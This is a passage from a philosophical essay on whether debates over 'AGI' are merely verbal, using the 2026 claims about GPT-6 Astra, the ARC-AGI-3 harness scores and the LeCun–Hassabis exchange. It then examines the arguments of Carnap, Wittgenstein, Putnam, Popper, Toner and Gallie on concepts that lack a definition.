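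Vermeulen (2013) objects in *Words Matter* that the method clears up one conversation but leaves the wider debate as confused as before. Suppose one philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another uses it for political violence meant to frighten a wider community. If they disagree about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants, the method correctly shows that their dispute is verbal. But the next two people to discuss terrorism will probably have the same dispute. Vermeulen proposes revising the word to suit the purposes of the debate, as economists did when they distinguished absolute from relative poverty.

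Chalmers has a reply, because he accepts that what a word should mean can be a real question. He thinks the dispute about Pluto is best understood as an argument over how astronomers should use "planet", given its role in science and culture. The method of elimination can show whether two people disagree about what an AI system does, but if a contract or law mentions AGI, someone will also have to decide what the word means there.

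### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important, since it can fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

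Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be "amazed if [Astra] really has matched all human cognitive capabilities". He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

The AGI Society, which runs a journal and a conference on the subject, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, but noted that none is generally accepted. The results were very uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, two tests of systems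 that carry out tasks on their own.

The comparison also had large gaps. It relied on evidence about earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The AGI Society also included ten varied tasks devised by Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus brought the tasks up again in reply to Huang.

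The comparison had to separate Astra's work from that of OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI presented an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. People can therefore agree that OpenAI's systems did something extraordinary and still disagree about what Astra can do.

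### Two correct scores on one test

The most widely quoted evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC puzzles that Chollet introduced. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The scores differ because ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, used two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls how it runs, including what it can use and remember. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The other harness is an adapter for OpenAI's own system. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses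 long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures are the best scores in each column, and they come from different settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. The amount of reasoning makes a large difference with the standard harness but very little with the adapter. Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

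OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave only the higher figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* went too far the other way by crediting the harness alone. A model can't play the games without some kind of harness, so both scores measure Astra together with the software around it. The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under identical conditions, while the higher one is more useful for learning what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

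OpenAI had already reported similar results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and its conversations condensed.

People in this dispute can accept both numbers and still disagree about which one matters for AGI. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, while someone else might count the memory features as part of the system. If they agree about how Astra performs with and without those features, their disagreement is about what to call AGI.

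ARC Prize itself was greatly impressed by Astra but declined to call it an AGI. It had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions people typically needed to finish each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI.

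### Three numbered senses

With "AGI" banned, one can give numbers to three of the definitions already described:

- An AGI₁ matches a well-educated adult in every main area of mental ability.
- An AGI₂ outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
- An AGI₃ can acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person.

Walsh's doubt is about something like a rather strict form of AGI₁. Brockman didn't say what he meant, but his emphasis on office tasks fits better with AGI₂, the definition in OpenAI's charter. If he meant AGI₂, he could accept that an eight-year-old beats Astra at something trivial and still say that AGI has arrived, without contradicting Walsh. Brockman and Huang might agree only in words, since Huang gave no definition and could have meant AGI₃.

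Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the claims about Astra on the ground that AGI has no sufficiently stable definition to judge them by. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Information Age quotes Johnson asking which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. These are good questions, and they apply to the word as Brockman and Huang used it. But they ask for exactly the kind of detail that the numbered senses begin to supply, and several factual questions survive the ban:

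- Are there simple mental tasks that most eight-year-olds can do and Astra can't?
- Does the system keep learning after its release?
- How often does it finish long, ill-specified work properly without a person stepping in?
- Does its efficiency in unfamiliar games carry over to situations without fixed rules?
- What share of paid work can it do at least as well as the people who now do it, and at what cost?

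People may have to apply the method more than once, as the question about learning shows. Astra works out the rules during a game and uses them later. One person might count that as learning, while another might require a lasting change in the model. They can ban "learn" as well and ask whether Astra handles the hundredth insurance claim better than the first because of the claims in between, and whether the improvement lasts a month. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't answer these questions, because a player can do very well at each game without remembering anything from the last one.

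Some people in the industry already discuss AGI in terms of specific abilities. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called such models AGI, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. One can describe what he thinks is missing without using the word "AGI".

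Forecasts differ in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be doing the work of every software developer within a year. Anyone can check that prediction in January 2027 without a theory of intelligence. At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade. People will need to know which sense of "AGI" he had in mind before they can check his forecast.

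The dispute over Astra is therefore partly about what "AGI" means. At least among people who accept the same test results, disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is verbal, but disagreement over the questions on the list is not.

### The *Nature* commentary

Seven months earlier, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, had argued that machines with general intelligence already existed. Their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), was about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they defined general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then explained this as having enough breadth and depth of ability, with people as the clear examples of how much is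 enough.

Their main argument is that, to be fair, we should judge machines by the same evidence we use for people. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. LLMs now perform at the level of human experts in a number of fields, which is more than we ask of most people.

Some of the replies turn out to be about the meaning of words. The philosopher Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues had already granted that LLMs don't form independent goals as people do. They compared an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when someone asks. If Conner accepts that description, the two sides agree that LLMs don't form goals as people do, and disagree about whether "general intelligence"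 requires that ability.

The same is true of learning from few examples. Critics point out that a child needs far less data than an LLM. Chen and colleagues accept this, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Even if everyone agrees on how long each player took, the slower learner is less intelligent on Chollet's definition and equally intelligent on a definition based on performance.

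Another philosopher, Daniel Story, found a shift in how the commentary uses "general intelligence". The commentary defines it by what humans can do, but when critics say that an intelligent system needs a body, it calls this a bias in favour of humans. It argues that people would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Story replies that the alien may well be intelligent, but that it would lack general intelligence as the commentary defines it if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and concludes that the bigger problem is the question the commentary asks. These charges of equivocation damage the argument as written, but they don't identify any ability that one side says LLMs have and the other says they lack.

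Gary Marcus and two colleagues have a more factual complaint. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that claims like this one confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. In the abstract of their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, he and his colleagues grant that LLMs write fluently in many fields and have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. The remaining dispute is about whether a system that does well on the tests will also cope when circumstances change in ways its developers didn't foresee. Researchers can investigate that by changing the circumstances, without using the word "intelligence".

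### Behaviour and what lies behind it

The hardest reply to classify comes from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous. Maudlin says that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle handle any task that consists of typed questions and replies, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so the right behaviour is not enough. When we call other people intelligent, we assume that they produce their answers much as we do, and we have good reason to, because they have human brains. We lack that reason with a computer. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but wouldn't be if we knew that many people were working hard to make convincing imitations.

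The table example shows that good answers alone don't guarantee intelligence, if we use the word as Maudlin does, but not that LLMs lack intelligence, since an LLM might work very differently from a table. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, and Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be that large. But that assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

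We can apply the method by banning the word "intelligence" and considering the sentence "LLMs produce their answers by processes that are like human thinking in the ways that matter." Maudlin doubts this, but if he became convinced it was true, he would presumably accept the commentary's conclusion. It is less clear how Chen and colleagues would respond if they became convinced it was false, because their argument about fairness can be read in two ways.

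On one reading of Chen and colleagues, behaviour is evidence of a further process inside a person or a machine. If LLMs turned out to lack that process, Chen and colleagues ought to change their minds. Their dispute with Maudlin is then a factual one about what happens inside an LLM and how much its behaviour reveals about that. On the other reading, general intelligence is just the ability to do enough things well enough, so discovering that LLMs lack the process would make no difference to them. They would be talking about performance and Maudlin about the process behind it, and an LLM could perform well without that process. They talk of inferring understanding from behaviour, which suggests the first reading, but they explain general intelligence in terms of breadth and depth, which suggests the second.

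Even on the factual reading, nobody can settle the matter yet. Maudlin admits that we don't understand how people think, so it is hard to say what would count as thinking in a similar way. The two sides might also interpret "in the ways that matter" differently. Still, further research on brains and LLMs could advance this part of the debate, which would be impossible if nothing were at issue.

A critic could still insist that the two sides disagree about intelligence itself, even after agreeing about every performance and process. That would make "intelligence" a bedrock word like "conscious". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, comes fairly close to this by describing intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. On this view, a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and saying that it does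 know the law claims something more. If the something more is a conscious experience of knowing, the two sides may well have a bedrock dispute, but it is about consciousness and would be clearer if they described it that way.

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, also gives a general reason to be wary of such claims, arguing that Chalmers's exception is too lenient. Two people who can't restate their dispute in other words may have different basic concepts, in which case they are still talking past each other but lack the words to show it. So being unable to restate a dispute about intelligence is not enough to show that it is more than verbal.

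### LeCun and Hassabis

Late in 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both this remark and Hassabis's public reply that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The two appear to contradict each other directly.

LeCun argues that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized. He says we seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine the problems we can't think about. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because we can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

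Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. He used "general" to mean that a system built like the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

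These replies use "general" in two senses. A mind is general₁ if it could learn anything computable with unlimited time, memory and data, and general₂ if it can learn to do nearly any possible task well with the resources it actually has. Hassabis says the human mind is general₁ but admits it is not general₂. LeCun also denies that it is general₂.

LeCun also co-wrote a longer answer, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors deny that they have confused anything and say that people are general in neither sense. That seems to leave a factual disagreement about general₁, but they also say that the question misses the point. Even if human brains could in theory compute anything, they argue, people with limited time, memory and attention can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Losing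 the argument about general₁ would therefore not persuade them to call people general, so by Chalmers's check it is not what keeps the dispute going.

The same is true of their claim that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, only good by human standards. In a similar example from Chalmers, one person says the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player. Hassabis would hardly deny that a computer can beat Carlsen, since he himself says Carlsen's play may not be strictly optimal.

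"I hate that term," LeCun said of AGI in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, where he proposed "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. Goldfeder and colleagues write that much of the disagreement about AI "stems less from evidence than from terminology". They also reject several definitions of AGI as inconsistent, arguing that people aren't truly general. That is a fair complaint about the name, but the definitions are still usable, just as biologists can identify guinea pigs even though the animals don't come from Guinea.

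They anticipate the objection that this is mere semantics, and reply that semantics are extremely important in defining the goal of an entire field. Researchers who believe human intelligence is general may set out to imitate it, and overlook useful things that people can't do. This dispute is about what a word ought to mean. It affects what researchers build, but LeCun and Hassabis can have it without disagreeing about the human mind.

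LeCun and Hassabis may well disagree about what large models can do. LeCun told the podcast that language models would not lead to human-level AI: "It's just not going to happen." Hassabis calls the large models behind today's AI approximate Turing machines, as he does the brain, which suggests he has more confidence in them. But their views are closer than their exchange of insults implies. Fortune reports that Hassabis doesn't expect AGI from models built exactly like today's either, and thinks it may take one or two more breakthroughs. Whether specialized systems will keep beating broader ones at particular tasks for the same cost is also an empirical question, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect that they typically will.

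### What was verbal and what was not

| Dispute | Verbal | Not verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang against Walsh | Whether Astra is "AGI", if they accept the same results | What Astra still fails at, whether it keeps learning, how reliable it is on long, ill-specified work |
| Chen and colleagues against Conner and Story | Whether independent goals or a body are part of "general intelligence" | Little, if they agree about what LLMs do |
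| Chen and colleagues against Marcus | How much flexibility "general" requires | Whether high test scores carry over to unfamiliar situations |
| Chen and colleagues against Maudlin | Whether "intelligence" means performance or the process behind it | What happens inside an LLM, and how much its behaviour reveals |
| LeCun against Hassabis | Whether the human mind is "general" | How far language models can go, and whether researchers should aim for specialized systems |

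In most of these disputes, the parties had no agreed definition but still disagreed about something that evidence could help settle. The middle column gives the critics of the debate some support, since it contains nearly all the headlines, but the debate would be empty only if the right-hand column were blank.

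## Must a word be defined before anyone can argue with it?

The factual questions about GPT-6 Astra became clear only once the word "AGI" was set aside. A critic could take this as support for the charge of emptiness, since perhaps people who argue about AGI say something of substance only when they stop using the word. That would save the charge's first premise, that a debate has content only if its central terms have a settled meaning. Some well-known twentieth-century philosophers made demands much like this premise, and others criticized those demands.

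### Verification

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers and scientists active in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a claim about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, gave an example in 1932. Someone invents the word "teavy" and says that some things are teavy and others are not, but that no observable signs show which are which. Carnap concludes that the word is meaningless, even if its inventor is sure they mean something by it.

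Some talk about AGI may be like this. Brockman and Huang gave no test in their announcements about Astra. If neither could say what failure by Astra would have made the announcement false, Carnap's objection would apply to them. It would not apply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify which test results would show that a system is not an AGI. The positivists wanted each claim to come with some way of testing it, but they didn't require everyone to use the same test. The critic needs that further requirement now that the complaint is about a lack of agreement.

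If meaning requires conclusive verification, as the positivists first held, then "all copper conducts electricity" is meaningless, because nobody can check every piece of copper. The positivists therefore loosened the verification principle to allow evidence that merely supports a claim. Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's formula, but it passes the looser version because an agent's results in a sample of environments are evidence about its score. Critics also asked what observation could verify the principle itself.

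### Explication

Carnap later worked more on repairing unclear words than on condemning them. He called this repair "explication", the replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful in research and, if possible, simple. It need not agree with the old one in every case. For example, whales used to count as fish, and Carnap thought biologists were right to reclassify them because the narrower concept of fish was more useful.

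Carnap's work on the word "confirm" shows what an explication can achieve. He distinguished two senses of the word. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and absolutely if it makes that probability higher than some threshold, such as one half. If a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, it confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. The philosopher Carl Hempel had earlier shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other, but some of those principles were about incremental confirmation and others were about absolute confirmation.

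An unclear word can ruin an argument, but Carnap thought a concept needs explication only if it is too unclear for the purpose at hand. He also thought explication has to start with the old word. In a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, he says that one cannot state the old concept exactly but should make it as clear as possible by "informal explanations and examples". If people could say nothing with an inexact word, they couldn't give these explanations or judge whether the replacement was similar enough to the old concept.

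The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. Someone who asks whether Astra is intelligent and is given ten test scores may reasonably feel that a different question has been answered. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems are only confusions of ordinary language, so we lose nothing by replacing them with clearer questions. That is about as much support as he gives to critics who call the AGI debate empty. But with "confirm" there was a proof that the principles led to absurdity, and these critics would need to find something comparable, because the lack of a definition isn't enough.

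Aguilera Briones calls AGI a defective concept in Carnap's sense, and asks what a replacement must be like for people to decide publicly whether a system qualifies. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other purposes would need other definitions. For example, a definition meant to trigger safety precautions early can allow false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public verdict. Carnap would not have objected, since he allowed one inexact concept to have several exact replacements.

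### Knowing examples without a definition

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates often asks people what courage or piety is, and finds fault with every definition they offer. In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused him of a fallacy, in a passage quoted by Wolfsdorf (2004) in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*. According to Geach, Socrates assumes that people who know they are using a word correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use in working out what it means. Geach answers that people know "heaps of things" without being able to define the words they use to state them. Most people know plenty of jokes, for instance, but would struggle to define a joke.

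Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held this view. Some point out that he uses examples himself. In the *Laches* he grants that soldiers who hold their position against the enemy are brave, and asks what they have in common with other brave people. Wolfsdorf argues that Plato nevertheless meant Socrates to hold the strong view, on which someone who doesn't know what courage is can't know whether any act is courageous. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Plato by arguing that he had a demanding idea of knowledge, which included being able to explain what one knows.

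Even the strong view gives little support to the charge that debates about artificial general intelligence are empty. It implies that people without a definition of courage don't know which acts are courageous. They can still say that a particular act was courageous, and they may be right.

Geach did think, however, that a discussion can start only if people broadly agree on either examples of the thing or a criterion for it. If they agree on neither, the discussion is "bound to be abortive", because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. The word "intelligent" passes this test easily, since all sides agree that an ordinary adult is more intelligent than a goldfish. "General intelligence" is a harder case, because Chen and colleagues use people as their clear examples of it, while LeCun denies that people have it. LeCun and Hassabis don't share a criterion either, so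 Geach would have expected their exchange to go badly. The argument over Astra has a better starting point, because most of the people in it at least accept human ability as the standard.

### Games

Geach learned a good deal from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that some words may have no definition. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests, and see whether they all have something in common. Many games have a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is playing a game that nobody wins. Chess takes skill, while some dice games take only luck. Wittgenstein finds no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like those in a family, where some members share a nose and others a way of walking.

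Bernard Suits, another philosopher, later disputed this by defining playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Philosophers test his definition by looking for games it leaves out, which they can do only because they recognize games without it.

Intelligence might be a family of this kind. A chess master, a quick-witted comedian and a good nurse may all be intelligent without sharing any one ability. If so, it would not be surprising that Legg and Hutter found 71 definitions, and having so many would not be a reason to stop talking about intelligence.

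But Wittgenstein's account gives little help with new cases. Nearly everything resembles nearly everything else in some way. A large language model resembles an intelligent person in its conversation and an encyclopedia in its store of facts, and the idea of family resemblance doesn't settle how many similarities are enough. Long usage has settled most cases of what counts as a game, but people have had only a few years to get used to machines like Astra. Wittgenstein says we can always draw a boundary for a special purpose, but whoever does so is deciding how to use the word.

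### Samples and experts

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), explains how people can use a word with a definite meaning that none of them could state. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam holds that they were still talking about different liquids. Each used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around him, and chemists only later found out what that was.

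Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. He still means elms when he says "elm", because others in his community can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour.

If "intelligence" works like "water", we can argue about it before anyone defines it. We can point to samples, such as a physicist solving a problem or a child learning to talk, and mean whatever they have in common. Some of us will be right about it and others wrong, even if scientists take a century to find out who.

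This depends on the samples having a common nature. Putnam says that pointing to a glass of water works only if the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people call water. If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker will withdraw the example and use some "fallback" condition. Sometimes the samples are of more than one kind, as with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If intelligence is like jade, there may be no single answer to whether a machine has it. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that even for substances, Putnam needs underlying essences to have a general notion of "same substance".

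Machines raise a further problem, because someone has to say in what respect a machine must be the same as the samples. Human beings give intelligent answers and produce them by a certain kind of process. Maudlin cares about the process, while Chen and colleagues, at least on one reading, care only about the performance. Pointing at a physicist doesn't settle which of them is right, because the physicist has both. We also can't leave the matter to the experts, as Putnam leaves elms to botanists, because the experts on AI are the people who disagree.

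Putnam's account may therefore work for "intelligence", if there is something suitable to discover. It is less promising for "AGI", because Gubrud introduced that term by describing machines that didn't exist, and there is still no machine that everyone would accept as a sample.

### Popper on puppies and sand dunes

Karl Popper was impatient with questions of the form "What is intelligence?" In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he considers the sentence "A puppy is a young dog." Read from left to right, it answers "What is a puppy?", and read from right to left, it answers "What shall we call a young dog?" Popper thinks scientists need only the second kind of answer. Their definitions are abbreviations, which they could replace with longer sentences.

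Popper also argues that nobody can define all their terms, because every definition uses more words that would themselves need defining. The first premise therefore fails if "settled meaning" means a definition. Geometers prove theorems about points without defining "point". The premise would also count against the critic, because the charge of emptiness relies on the terms "content" and "meaning", and philosophers have no agreed definition of either.

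Popper's example of a useful vague term is "sand dune". Geologists usually don't need to say how high a heap of sand must be to count as one. When the height matters, they can write about "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high". People who discuss AI can likewise replace "AGI" with a description of the system they have in mind whenever their argument depends on which system they mean.

This advice is less helpful when people care about the word itself. Many people care whether we call a machine intelligent, while nobody minds whether we call a young dog a puppy. Popper's views are also awkward for some AGI enthusiasts, because he admired theories that rule things out and can therefore be proved wrong. The forecast "AGI will arrive by 2030" rules out very little if the forecaster can wait until 2030 to define AGI.

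### A fuzzy cloud

The logician Gottlob Frege would have rejected Popper's acceptance of a vague word like "dune". Pennanen reports in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* that Frege held that a definition must settle, for every object, whether the concept applies to it. By that standard, "tall" and "bald" do not express proper concepts, and most of what people say to each other would be empty.

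Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a more forgiving account of vagueness in a 2026 essay. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When researchers began using the term in the early 2000s, each AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam or reading postcodes. All the ideas in the cloud were a long way off, so the term was a handy way to point in their general direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud, satisfying some people's definitions and falling well short of others', so listeners now take the term to mean different things. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with tools, another means an AI that could run civilization without us, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included.

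Toner blames this partly on the uneven way AI has developed. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead they became very good at some things while remaining poor at others. The old usage therefore depended on a wrong guess about how AI would develop.

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar comparison on X. He described a drive from Los Angeles to the Bay Area in which confusion about the destination grows as one gets closer. San Jose is about 340 miles from Los Angeles and San Francisco about 380. Two people sharing a car could drive most of the way without noticing that they had different cities in mind, but they would have to settle the question before they reached San Jose.

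Irving disagreed with Toner about whether the term is still useful. Toner thinks people should drop it, and that it may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The car comparison could support either side. The people in the car now need to name a city, but a friend in New York who wants to know how the trip is going may be happy to hear they have nearly reached the Bay Area. Similarly, an engineer choosing what to build next needs a more exact term than "AGI", but "AGI" may be exact enough for a minister wondering whether to take AI seriously.

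The comparison is also a little too favorable to the term, because San Jose and San Francisco lie in roughly the same direction from Los Angeles, whereas progress toward one definition of AGI may not be progress toward another. Training a model on expert knowledge may bring it much closer to outperforming people at paid work without improving its ability to learn from a few examples.

Toner suggests replacing "AGI" with much clearer milestones, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, or AI that could keep itself going without people to supply its energy and chips. Another of her suggestions, AI "as adaptable as humans", seems less vague than "AGI" but still vague. She thinks a term's usefulness depends on how far away the thing it names is, and superintelligence is still far enough away that she is content to keep the word for now. The first premise doesn't allow for a term's usefulness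 to change with distance. But in 2005 people could truthfully say that spam filters were nowhere near AGI, even though the term was no more precise then than it is today.

### Gallie's champions

People can usually deal with vagueness and ambiguity by being more specific. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) is about words that people keep arguing over even after they have done this. Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end to the season. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays best. They disagree about which team is best and about what it takes to play well.

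Gallie thinks that art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life are contested in much the same way. He gives seven conditions, which "AGI" meets to varying degrees:

| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Largely, since "intelligent" is usually praise |
| The achievement has several parts, but people value it as a whole | Yes: memory, reasoning, learning and so on |
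| People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders | Yes: Chollet puts efficient learning first, OpenAI's charter paid work |
| What counts as the achievement can change in unpredictable ways | Yes, as the important tasks change |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and has some appreciation of their criteria | Often, though some speakers give no criteria |
| All sides trace their use to an original example whose authority they accept | Doubtful: the human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general |
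| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop the achievement | Unclear: it has led to better tests and also to confusion |

Gallie's last two conditions are needed because, as he admits, the first five don't distinguish a contested concept from a thoroughly confused one, where people haven't noticed that they are talking about different things. The supporters in his example are having a real argument because all the teams are trying to carry on an admired earlier team's way of playing. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers this shared example the key to Gallie's theory and compares it to Putnam's samples of water. If that is right, "AGI" faces the same difficulty as before, because there is no agreed sample.

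Aguilera Briones claims only a partial fit with Gallie's conditions, leaves open whether the two sides share an original example, and says the argument doesn't depend on it. But a shared example is one of the two conditions Gallie uses to tell a contest from a confusion, so the partial fit can't show which of the two this debate is.

If intelligence is a contested concept, that does not support the charge that debates about it are empty. Gallie insists that disputes over such concepts are genuine and rest on "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", even though no argument will end them. He describes a wavering supporter of one team who changes sides after seeing a rival team play brilliantly. The performance also impresses the other supporters, but they don't change sides. They can all recognize it as a point in the rival's favour, which would be impossible if they were arguing about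 nothing.

### Yes and no for the same system

Aguilera Briones relies on a simpler sign that AGI is a contested concept. If a definition gives both "yes" and "no" for the same system, depending on how people turn it into a test, then it is contested and "not merely immature."

This doesn't follow. When a question gets both a yes and a no, a word in it has more than one sense or more than one test. That is compatible with immaturity, since young sciences often have rival measures. The answer to "Does the test result confirm that the patient has the disease?" also depends on the sense of "confirm", and Carnap dealt with that by distinguishing the senses. Whales were fish on one use of the word "fish" and not on another, and biologists settled on the use that served them best.

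Better evidence of a contest would be that people understand the different senses and still refuse to give up the word. There is some evidence of this. Aguilera Briones cites the reaction to a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Critics largely accepted what the model could do but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. But people may hold on to a word simply because the label has practical effects. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, notes that whether we call an act "torture" can greatly affect how people treat it, even when everyone knows what was done. The label "AGI" brings prestige and money, so a company has reason to want it for its own product whether or not Gallie's theory applies.

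Agreed measurements could end the contest over a particular system, if it did well enough on all of them. If one team bowled faster, straighter and with more spin than any other, its rivals' supporters would have little to say. Similarly, if a machine met every definition that anyone had proposed, people could call it an AGI without first choosing between them. Some would probably then propose a new requirement, such as having a body. Gallie expects such revisions. In a footnote he concedes that experience might lead everyone to accept one ranking of the parts if new circumstances could not always reveal new virtues. So the contest is endless only as long as people remain free to revise the standard. People who adopt a fixed list of tasks, like the one Togelius considered and rejected, give up that freedom while they use the list.

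People can also agree on a definition for a limited purpose. Pennanen notes that Gallie didn't rule out temporary agreement for practical reasons. The parties to a bet about AGI can choose a test and a date and settle the bet by the result, while still disagreeing about what intelligence is. Aguilera Briones allows that the field might one day converge on a convention but says this would not be enough for governance, because it would still matter who chose the definition and who could change it. That is a reasonable concern about fairness and accountability, but it doesn't show that the contest can't end.

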